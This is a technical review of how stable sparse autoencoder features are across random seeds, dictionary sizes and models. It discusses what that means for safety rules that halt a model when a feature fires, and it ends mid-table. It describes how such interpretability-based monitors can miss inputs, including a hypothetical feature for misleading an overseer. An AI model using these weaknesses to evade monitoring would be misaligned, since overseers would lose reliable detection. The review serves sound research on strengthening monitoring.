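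*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls a type of SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data must give almost the same dictionary and codes, ignoring the order and signs of the features. Researchers can test for this by training twice and comparing the results, because the definition doesn't assume that the model has any "true" features.

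A stable dictionary does not ensure stable codes. Take four features in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that the SAE may use two at a time. The activation (1.4, 1.4) has two perfect descriptions:

1.4 × (1, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 1) = (1.4, 1.4)

1.0 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 1.4)

Two encoders could share the same dictionary and both have no reconstruction error, even though one uses the first pair of features and the other uses the second. A rule that halts the model when feature 1 is active would then work with the first encoder but never trigger with the second.

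Nelson and colleagues build their impossibility theorem on the same construction in more dimensions. They show that, for some dictionaries, any accurate encoder that uses at most k features has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. In their example, all the features lie in a space of only k dimensions, so they are far more crowded than in a real dictionary. The theorem therefore shows that comparing dictionaries isn't enough, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs have the same problem.

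### The restricted isometry condition

The two descriptions are possible because the four directions overlap so much. The *restricted isometry property* rules this out. It requires that, for every code z with few active features, the rebuilt activation Dz has nearly the same length as the code:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here δ is a number below 1, and smaller is better. To see why the condition makes codes unique, suppose two codes with k active features each gave the same activation. The dictionary would then map their difference, which has at most 2k non-zero entries, to zero. If the condition holds for all codes with up to 2k active features, this can happen only if the two codes are identical. In the example above, the difference is (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1), which has a squared length of 5.92 but produces an activation of length 0, so the condition fails.

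Checking the condition directly is impractical for a real dictionary, because 4,096 features with 40 active at a time give more than 10⁹⁶ combinations. Nelson and colleagues therefore check only combinations that the data produce. Their *approximate* restricted isometry property combines the active features of two independent inputs and requires the condition to hold for the combined set. To measure how well a set meets it, they sum each feature's squared cosine similarities with the others, then average these sums over the set. The four features in the plane score 1.46. A standard TopK SAE trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, scored 0.183 on the combinations most likely to be a problem.

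The positive theorem covers two SAEs that both meet the approximate condition and reconstruct every activation with an error of at most ε. Each feature must also appear in varied combinations with other features, so that no two always occur together, and the feature strengths in each combination must vary enough to span its subspace. The two dictionaries and their codes are then the same except for order, sign and a remaining difference that shrinks to zero as ε does.

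The proof matches subspaces first, then single features. Each combination of k features spans a subspace, and two accurate SAEs must fit nearly the same subspace to the same group of activations. If two subspaces in one SAE share a single feature, the corresponding subspaces in the other must also share exactly one, so those two features match.

While formalising the proof in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak, and they replaced it. Lean has now checked the proof of the explicit error bounds, which starts from a version of the assumptions without probabilities. The derivation of that version from the new assumption is written out but has not been checked in Lean.

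Current SAEs are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. With k = 40, its bound requires every reconstruction error to be below about 0.7% of the length of the longest activation, even if everything else is ideal. The TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1, which corresponds to a typical error of about 40% of an activation's length. The theorem identifies what might make SAEs stable, but experiments are needed to determine whether they are.

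### What happened when they trained SAEs twice

Nelson and colleagues compared a standard TopK SAE with three modified versions. AbsTopK allows negative strengths, so one feature can cover two opposite directions. iSAE adds a penalty for overlapping features, and iSAE-ME also computes each code in five steps instead of one. They trained each version several times from different seeds and matched the features in each pair of dictionaries. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine similarity of the matched features. Overlap is the number of features active in both codes for an input, divided by the number active in either.

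| Data | SAE | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap in active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

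The synthetic data in the table come from 4,096 known random directions, and iSAE-ME recovered almost the same features every time. On a harder synthetic set with clustered directions, its overlap was 0.873. The comparison somewhat favors the modified versions, because the data contain negative strengths, which a standard TopK SAE can't represent with a single feature.

The order changed on Pythia-160M, where iSAE-ME reconstructed the activations most accurately but was the least stable of the four. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training it, a plausible but untested explanation. Whatever the cause, a low reconstruction error is not evidence that another run would find the same features.

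Each code has 40 active features, so an overlap of 0.398 means that two runs share about 23 of them on a typical input and differ on the other 17. Suppose an operator writes the rule "halt if feature 5 fires", retrains the SAE, and moves the rule to the best-matching new feature. For an average feature, the new rule would miss roughly four in ten of the inputs that triggered the old one, and would halt on about as many inputs that the old one let through. The dictionaries' similarity of 0.813 is a poor indicator of these errors.

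Some rules would do better than the average. A feature that fires strongly may be more stable than one that barely makes the top 40, so a high threshold might help. The operator can also keep the original SAE, which always gives the same code for the same activation. But the low overlap is still a problem because, if an equally good SAE would not have triggered the alarm, the alarm partly reflects a particular training run and not just the state of the model.

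It isn't clear how much a better encoder would help. Nelson and colleagues also computed codes with a search algorithm that picks features one at a time for each input. With the AbsTopK dictionaries on synthetic data, the search raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so the encoder was the main problem there. With the TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M, it lowered the overlap to 0.350.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by testing SAEs on new combinations of concepts. In a small version of their set-up, an SAE sees concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together during training, and is then tested on 1 and 3 together. SAEs did badly at such tasks. Searching for the best code for each input was not enough to close the gap when they used the learned dictionary, but it worked almost perfectly with the true one. The SAEs failed mainly because their learned features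 pointed in substantially wrong directions.

This matters for safety because a harmful request may combine familiar elements in an unfamiliar way. Nelson and colleagues note that their theorem covers only the distribution of data on which the SAEs were trained, so it gives no guarantee for such a request.

A model may represent a concept that no single weighted sum of its raw activation can read reliably, so writing a rule as such a sum is not necessarily safer than using a learned dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that, in theory, with a million possible concepts and 100 present at once, a search that exploits sparsity can recover them from about 920 dimensions, while a weighted sum needs about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096, enough for the search but not for the weighted sum. The practical evidence is more mixed. On Pythia-70M, only one of the unsupervised methods they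 tested beat a classifier trained on raw activations, and it was a per-input search with a learned dictionary.

### A theory of atomic features

Nelson and colleagues compare SAEs of the same size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask what dictionaries of different sizes should have in common. They postulate that a model's representation of any input is exactly a sum of at most K features from a dictionary of M, and that the dictionary satisfies a version of the restricted isometry property. They call these features atomic.

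If the inputs cover every combination of K atoms richly enough, no other exact dictionary can describe all the inputs with fewer than K features each, and any with fewer than M features in total needs at least 2K of them for some inputs.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the reason with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and saves a word by calling the scene a "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, this person has to add a second invented word, "nosidewalk". The vocabulary is then no smaller than "tree" and "sidewalk", and describing a lone tree takes two words instead of one.

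Real SAEs are probably too small to contain every atom. Peng and colleagues' *recovery principle* describes what such an SAE learns if it has m features, allows the right number of them to be active and is trained nearly as well as possible. It recovers each atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

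They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data, the overlap never exceeded 15%.

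The theory also offers an explanation for features that mix several ideas, which Peng and colleagues call molecules. One feature in a 4,096-feature SAE responded to the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while an SAE with 131,072 features had a separate feature for each. In another case, a small SAE had one feature for words beginning with "a", medium-sized SAEs split it into features for "ab", "ap" and so on, and the largest had both the general feature and the specific ones. The general feature was no longer lost at medium sizes when the smaller SAEs could use as many features per input as the largest, so the loss may have been caused by too low a limit. A safety rule written on a molecule would fire for every idea in it, and the rule's author might notice only some of them.

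These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that atoms exist. Many features could persist across sizes even if the postulate were only roughly true, and nobody has yet run the same tests on the internal activations of a chat model. Changing only the seed still altered many features, and the share that matched fell from 91.8% at size 512 to 54.5% at size 32,768. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their uniqueness theorem is so strong that a reader could take it as evidence against the postulate.

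Even if the theory is right, its guarantee mainly covers common features. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of atoms that an SAE is sure to recover grows only with the square root of its size. For an SAE with 131,072 features, that is about 362 atoms, times an unknown constant. SAEs recovered many more in simulations, but the real data also showed a bias towards common features. In SAEs with 16,384 features or more, a feature's frequency predicted, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92, whether it would persist in larger SAEs.

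If a model has a feature for misleading an overseer, that feature is probably rarely active on ordinary text. An operator could train the SAE on text where the behaviour is common, as refusals are in chat data, but would need human judgement before training to decide which behaviour to look for and where to find examples.

### Stable features that don't matter

The conditions of these theorems don't involve harm. Temperature, for example, is close to an ideal natural latent whether or not the gas is poisonous. The largest SAE in Peng and colleagues' study has features for potato cultivars and for the small print about daily values on food labels. Even if such features reappeared in every trained dictionary, they would be useless for most safety rules.

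More stable features weren't more useful in Nelson and colleagues' tests either. On Pythia-160M, the standard TopK SAE was slightly better than the three modified versions at picking out known concepts, with an accuracy of 0.909 against 0.906 to 0.908. It was also best at removing misleading cues from a classifier, scoring 0.381 against 0.348 for the next best. AbsTopK, the most stable version, came last or nearly last on both tests.

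To connect a feature with harm, people still need labelled outcomes, a trusted set, a reference example or an experiment that changes the feature and observes what the model does. If the same feature reappears in the new dictionary whenever someone retrains the SAE, that evidence remains useful, and an operator can combine this year's incidents with last year's.

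## Retraining the dictionary with a new random seed

An SAE begins training with random numbers in its encoder and decoder, and the seed determines which ones. If researchers train a second SAE on the same activations in the same order and change only the seed, any difference between the two dictionaries comes from the training procedure rather than from the language model or its text. Several groups have run this experiment, and the share of features that reappear in the second dictionary ranges from under 2% to about 80%, partly because the groups count them in different ways.

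### Matching features between runs

Because the numbering changes between runs, feature 5 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 20,117 in the other. Paulo and Belrose match features using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in the first dictionary with exactly one in the second and maximizes the total similarity. Nearest-neighbour matching requires less computation. It matches each feature in the first dictionary to the most similar one in the second, even if several features share a match.

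The two methods can disagree, as in this invented table of cosine similarities:

| | New feature 1 | New feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old feature A | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Old feature B | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A and B with new feature 1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with 1 and B with 2, because that gives a higher total similarity (0.95 + 0.50) than the reverse (0.30 + 0.90). With a threshold of 0.7, B therefore has a counterpart under nearest-neighbour matching but not under the Hungarian algorithm. Such cases are rare in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share of matched features with either method, as did Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

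The threshold matters more. Most of these studies use a cosine similarity of 0.7. Two features are very unlikely to reach that by chance, since two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average similarity of about 0.035, ignoring the sign. But a threshold of 0.7 still counts two features as the same when they are about 46 degrees apart, which is generous.

Researchers also differ in what they compare. Some compare only the decoder's feature directions, while Paulo and Belrose's stricter test also covers the encoder, which determines when a feature fires. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both tests to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one set-up, 48% of the features passed the decoder test, but under 2% passed the stricter one.

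### How much two runs share

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that ordinary ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned similar features from different seeds. They also trained SAEs to preserve the model's final predictions instead of the activations at one layer. Those SAEs learned quite different features with each seed. This means many different dictionaries can keep a model's output nearly intact.

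Paulo and Belrose then tested TopK SAEs. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of them. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, shared 30%. When they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

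Many of the unmatched features have good labels. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 for predicting where the feature fires. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responds to small groups of characters inside longer words. So an accurate label doesn't show that a feature will reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a new seed.

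Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This is the average cosine similarity of all matched pairs, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the features match. If 60% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the other 40% had 0.55, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of the features would fail the usual threshold. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, report both measures for three dictionaries trained on Pythia-70M. The average similarity was 0.79, and 64% of the features had a match in both other runs.

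Differences in dictionary size and sparsity explain another part of the gap. Song and colleagues used dictionaries half the size of those Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia, and for each type of SAE they chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries shared fewer features as they grew and as k, the number of active features per input, increased. An operator can therefore make features more stable by choosing the settings well, which is Song and colleagues' main point.

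The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. Song and colleagues rank TopK above ReLU, while Paulo and Belrose find the reverse, as do Gerasimov and colleagues. Many features in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE hardly ever fired, which lowered its average and may partly explain the disagreement.

Rare features are generally less consistent. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, the rarest group, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 across runs, compared with 0.96 for the most common group.

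A mismatch between runs doesn't prove that either dictionary is wrong. Song and colleagues created artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with room for 160. The learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but the average similarity between two runs was only 0.77. With so much spare room, an SAE learns several versions of the same true feature, and the versions differ from run to run. When the data contained 800 true features and the SAE had room for 80, similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and similarity between runs fell to 0.60.

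### Ninety-six dictionaries

Comparing two runs can't distinguish a feature that nearly always returns from one that happened to return once. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a k of 64. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. A feature with a match in 76 of those 95 has an estimated *reappearance probability* of 0.80.

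The average was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. Most returned in nearly every run, and a smaller group returned in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability of returning is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They then compared several types of SAE. In the table below, explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

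| SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Among the TopK SAEs, those that reconstruct better are less stable. The ReLU SAE is the most stable but reconstructs least accurately. JumpReLU reconstructs as well as the best TopK SAE with about a third as many unstable features, which is better than this trade-off would suggest. Small differences between rows may not mean much, because Gerasimov and colleagues elsewhere give different figures, 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable, for what looks like the same TopK setting.

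The layer and the model also make a large difference. In GPT-2, 21.9% of the features were unstable at layer 4 and 3.1% at layer 10. In Gemma-2 2B, a newer and larger model from Google, only 0.5% were unstable at layer 18. The effect of dictionary size was inconsistent. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the unstable share to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at one layer of Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries agree less does not always hold.

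When Gerasimov and colleagues lengthened training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%.

A rule that needs many features may not survive retraining, even if each feature is stable. Suppose a rule uses ten features, each with a reappearance probability of 0.95. If they return independently, the chance that all ten return is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about four in ten retrainings would leave the rule without a feature it needs. With ten features of average stability (0.75), the chance that all return is about 6%. Without the assumption of independence, the chance for the ten stable features could be as high as 95%, if they always disappeared together, or as low as 50%, if no two ever disappeared in the same run.

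### What the unstable features do

Unstable features tend to fire less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%, and they tend to concern spelling. For example, one unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tro", while one stable feature responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

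To find out how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted either stable or unstable features from the reconstructed activations and fed the result back into GPT-2. They deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones fire less often. Deleting the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's ability to predict the next token. Deleting the stable features did much more damage to both.

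These tests measure average effects on ordinary web text, which reveal little about rare features, so they don't show that an operator can safely ignore the unstable ones. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) show how much disagreement between runs such averages can hide. They ranked features by energy, the average of their squared strength. The weakest features, which together supplied 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement between dictionaries, while the strongest, which supplied half the energy, accounted for 16–29%.

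Most unstable features probably represent word fragments and are irrelevant to safety rules, but they may include some of the rare features that such rules need.

### A network that never learned anything

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. Such a network has learned no concepts for its features to reflect. The share of stable features collapsed, although the SAEs had the same design and training. Many features of the untrained network nevertheless got labels with high scores.

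This is a serious problem for rules that depend on names. An automatic labeller can find a plausible description for a feature that corresponds to nothing in the network, because the text that activates the feature may still have something in common. Checking whether a feature reappears after retraining with a new seed is a better test here and needs no labels. It also rules out one simple explanation for stable features, that any SAE would find them in this kind of text regardless of the model.

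### Different features in the same subspace

When a feature doesn't reappear after retraining, the new dictionary may have lost the information, or it may describe the same information with different features. For example, an activation's component in some plane might be (3, 4). One run might learn the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have strengths of 3 and 4. Another might learn (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which have strengths of 5 and 0. Both pairs reconstruct this component exactly, but they have no feature in common.

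The rule "halt if the first feature exceeds 4" triggers in the second run but not in the first. A rule about the whole plane, such as "halt if the length exceeds 4.5", triggers in both runs because (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5.

Length alone can't distinguish (5, 0) from (0, 5), which may mean very different things. A reference example can, though somebody has to choose it. Suppose the activation of a known harmful case points along (0, 1) in the first run's coordinates and (0.8, 0.6) in the second's. Its cosine similarity with the new activation is 0.8 in both, so a rule based on that similarity doesn't depend on which features the SAE happened to learn.

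Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that real dictionaries behave somewhat like this. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features roughly as well as for those within the same run. They also trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions alone, and it worked about as well on a new run's dictionary as on the one it was trained on.

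But the shared subspace is very large. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and the unstable features effectively use about 450 to 500 of them, compared with about 620 for an equally large group of stable features. An operator would learn very little from a rule about such a large part of the space. For the reference-example method to work well, researchers would have to divide the subspace into small ones that each reappear after retraining, like the plane above, which Gerasimov and colleagues didn't do.

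Gerasimov and colleagues did show that the mechanism works in principle. They generated data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. The features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the subspace they spanned was much more similar across runs than expected by chance. They note that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

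### Predicting stability from one run

Training 96 dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so an operator would like to predict from just one which features will reappear. Lim and colleagues computed six statistics for each feature in a single TopK dictionary, including how often it fires, how strongly, and how much the reconstruction worsens without it. A simple classifier using all six distinguished stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone.

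The best single statistic was *neighbour crowding*, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, with an AUROC of 0.816. More crowded features were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because it seemed that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while an SAE could arrange its features in a crowded region in many ways, as in the plane above.

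Lim and colleagues tested whether features in crowded regions find matches only by luck, since a new dictionary with many features in the same area could contain a similar one by chance. They compared when the matched features fired. The strengths of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. The agreement was strongest in the most crowded regions. They also rotated the second dictionary at random, which kept its internal arrangement but destroyed any correspondence with the first. After the rotation, crowding no longer predicted whether a feature had a match.

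The paper suggests that crowded regions contain important concepts, so every run devotes many features to them. This fits poorly with the idea that features are unstable because an SAE can use any of many directions in a shared subspace. The two explanations could each hold for different features, and the high correlation shows only that the stable features in crowded regions are real matches.

The method could help an operator choose which features to build a rule on, but someone has to train several dictionaries at least once so the classifier can learn to recognize stable features. A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked nearly as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics, which raised the score to 0.772. They left out features that matched in only one of the two other runs, which made the task easier.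 They also left out features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, and a feature for a rare kind of harm could easily be among them.

### Matched features with different effects

Two features can match by the usual test and still have different functions. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that features in two perfectly accurate SAEs can have identical directions and never fire on the same input. For example, one might fire only on French text and the other only on German. Two features can also point in unrelated directions but always fire together.

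Partial matches are common enough to be a further problem. In a small model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found two features from different runs that both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Their method assigned almost all of the first feature's activity on stories about families to the second, but this made up only about 55% of the second feature's activity. A rule moved from the first feature to the second could therefore trigger in many new situations.

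If a rule responds by deleting a feature, it matters whether deleting the feature's match from another training run has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that process images. Li deleted a feature at one layer, ran the rest of the network, and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the feature's match. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change.

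In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. These rates were far above chance, since none of the 4,608 pairs with shuffled partners passed. High similarity did not guarantee a pass. In the setting with the fewest passes, 208 of the 512 pairs with a similarity above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder failed.

A formula explains why 0.7 is too low. Measured at the layer where the deletion takes place, the error is

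1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ (rho) is the similarity of their firing patterns, and r is the strength of the second feature relative to the first. If two features fire identically, r and ρ are both 1. With c at 0.7, the error is then 0.6, more than twice the limit. The pair would need a c of at least 0.875 to pass. Li found that this cheap calculation correctly predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of the pairs, although one pair that passed the calculation kept failing the test on new images.

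Li also tried to replace a missing feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the new dictionary. Of the 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs in each setting, this worked for at most 11. So even if two dictionaries cover the same subspace, no fixed combination of new features may do what the old one did, because the new features divide the inputs differently. These results come from image networks and may not carry over to language models, particularly since some of the SAEs had hundreds of active features at once. Still, anyone who moves a rule to a new dictionary should retest the response as well as the detector.

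### Freezing the dictionary

An operator can avoid most of these problems by training one dictionary and keeping it. If feature 5 in that dictionary reliably separates new harmful cases from harmless ones, it does so whether or not another seed would have produced it. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than as a list of the features the model really uses.

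This reply is largely right for a single operator whose model doesn't change, but the choice of dictionary is still arbitrary. In Paulo and Belrose's nine runs, every dictionary had features that all the others lacked. The best indicator of some kind of harm might exist only in a dictionary that the operator never trained, and the operator couldn't tell this from the frozen one. Two companies could use the same model, labelled cases and procedure and still end up with alarms that trigger on different inputs.

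Freezing the dictionary also makes it harder for outsiders to check a rule. Someone who trains a new dictionary may find nothing that corresponds to feature 5 and can't tell whether that is because the rule is mistaken or because the seed was different. With a copy of the frozen dictionary, they can test the rule on new cases, but they can't reproduce how the operator arrived at it. Song and colleagues accept that exploratory research can do without stable features but argue that safety claims need a measured level of stability.

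The operator may also pick a feature that fits the labelled cases by luck. Suppose a dictionary had 16,384 useless features that each fired on a random half of all inputs. With five harmful and five harmless cases, each feature would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing on all the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones, so about 16 features would fit by luck. Testing the chosen feature on new cases would expose this error. Training more dictionaries wouldn't, because even a feature that appears in every dictionary can fit ten cases by luck.

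The operator will probably have to retrain the dictionary eventually, for example because the company has updated the model. The operator could then keep the labelled cases instead of the feature. For each new dictionary, a program would search for features that separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones, set a new threshold, and test the result on cases it has not used. The same feature doesn't have to return, as long as some feature or combination of features separates the cases. Nelson and colleagues' comparison of four kinds of SAE supports this approach, since the four differed in stability but were almost equally good at picking out known concepts.

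The labels then carry the human judgement from one dictionary to the next, along with any labelling errors. The approach also needs enough labelled cases for both the search and the test, and these are hardest to get for rare and serious harms. With only one or two cases, the operator could use them as reference examples and recompute their feature strengths in each new dictionary.

### Remedies and what they cost

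Gerasimov and colleagues tried to make the dictionary itself more stable. They pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable features. It was slightly better at picking out known concepts (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly worse on two tests of how precisely one can edit a concept. The method requires training several SAEs instead of one. The brief further training also made some of the chosen features less stable, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

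The method's greater drawback for safety may be that it tends to exclude rare features. It selects features that appear reliably across runs, so a rare feature found in only a few runs is among the first excluded. An operator could deliberately keep certain rare features, but would need labelled cases or some other reason to know which ones.

An ensemble combines the features from every run. The simplest version that Gerasimov and colleagues describe joins several dictionaries end to end. Eight dictionaries of 16,384 features give 131,072 features, with up to eight near-copies of every stable one. The larger set is more likely to include a useful rare feature, but a program searching it is also much more likely to find one that fits the labels by luck. Since new features were still appearing in Paulo and Belrose's ninth run, a second ensemble would probably differ from the first.

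Penalties and constraints on training reduce the number of solutions an SAE can choose from. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty for large weights to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The share of working features that passed the strict matching test in all three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. The starting share was unusually low compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for two runs on a similar model. The penalty also disabled about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one case. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't test whether an ordinary SAE of that size would do as well.

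An ordered dictionary requires the first few features to give a rough reconstruction by themselves, the next few to improve it, and so on. This removes some of the freedom to rearrange features. HierarchicalTopK is a related design that makes one dictionary work with several limits on the number of active features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, it cut the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8%, with a small loss in explained variance. They also changed the training loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little, which reduced instability but made the reconstruction much worse. *Beyond SAEs* is one of several recent attempts to get consistent features from sparse coding, which searches for the best code for each input.

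Like the method in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), archetypal SAEs are designed to be consistent across runs. They tie each feature to typical examples in the training data, so that every run has the same anchors. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports an experiment that separates the effect of this constraint from the effect of how training begins. The table gives an instability score (lower is better) and R², which measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations (higher is better).

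| SAE | Instability, DINOv2 | R², DINOv2 | Instability, Pythia-160M | R², Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary TopK SAE was the most stable of the three when every run started from the same directions, taken from clusters in the data. It also reconstructed activations better than the archetypal SAE. The stability therefore seems to come from the shared starting directions, not from the archetypal SAE's constraint.

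A shared start takes little effort and keeps a rule's features in place when an operator retrains. But it makes agreement between runs much weaker evidence that a feature belongs to the model, because the runs are no longer independent. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, after learning from its developers that every SAE in it began from the same seed. An operator who wants both stable features and independent evidence could use a shared start for the dictionary in service and train a few others from different seeds for comparison.

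## Changing the size of the dictionary or the model underneath

An operator may want a larger dictionary because the current one misses something, or may have to move a rule to a newer model. Changing the dictionary's size alters the features in fairly regular ways, so the operator can partly predict what will happen to a rule. Changing the model is harder to handle because the activations themselves change.

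### Splitting and absorption

Base64 is a way of writing any computer file as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for it in a small language model. With a larger dictionary, they found three features instead: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called *feature splitting*. If an operator moved a rule from the original feature to the most similar new one, the rule would cover only part of what it used to.

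An operator with labelled examples can manage splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues detect it in *A is for Absorption* (2024) by adding features to a simple classifier one at a time. In one dictionary, adding a second feature made the classifier noticeably better at recognising words that begin with L, because one feature covered uppercase L and the other lowercase. A rule that uses both features works as the original rule did before the split.

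*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE for Gemma-2 2B in which feature 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most such words but not on "short", which has its own feature, 1085. When they deleted feature 1085, the model became much less likely to give S as the first letter of "short". When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from feature 1085, deleting what remained of it had no significant effect. The feature for "short" had absorbed the information about the word's first letter.

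Absorption happens because it makes the code sparser. Suppose that requests about poison produce the activation (1, 0) and requests about arsenic, which is a poison, produce (1, 1). If the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), describing an arsenic request takes both, each at strength 1. If the second feature points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can describe the request alone, at strength 1.41. Both descriptions are exact, but with λ = 0.1 the L1 penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.14. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the k places for another feature.

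| Request | Activation | Strengths before absorption | Strengths after absorption | "Halt if feature 1 exceeds 0.5", after absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
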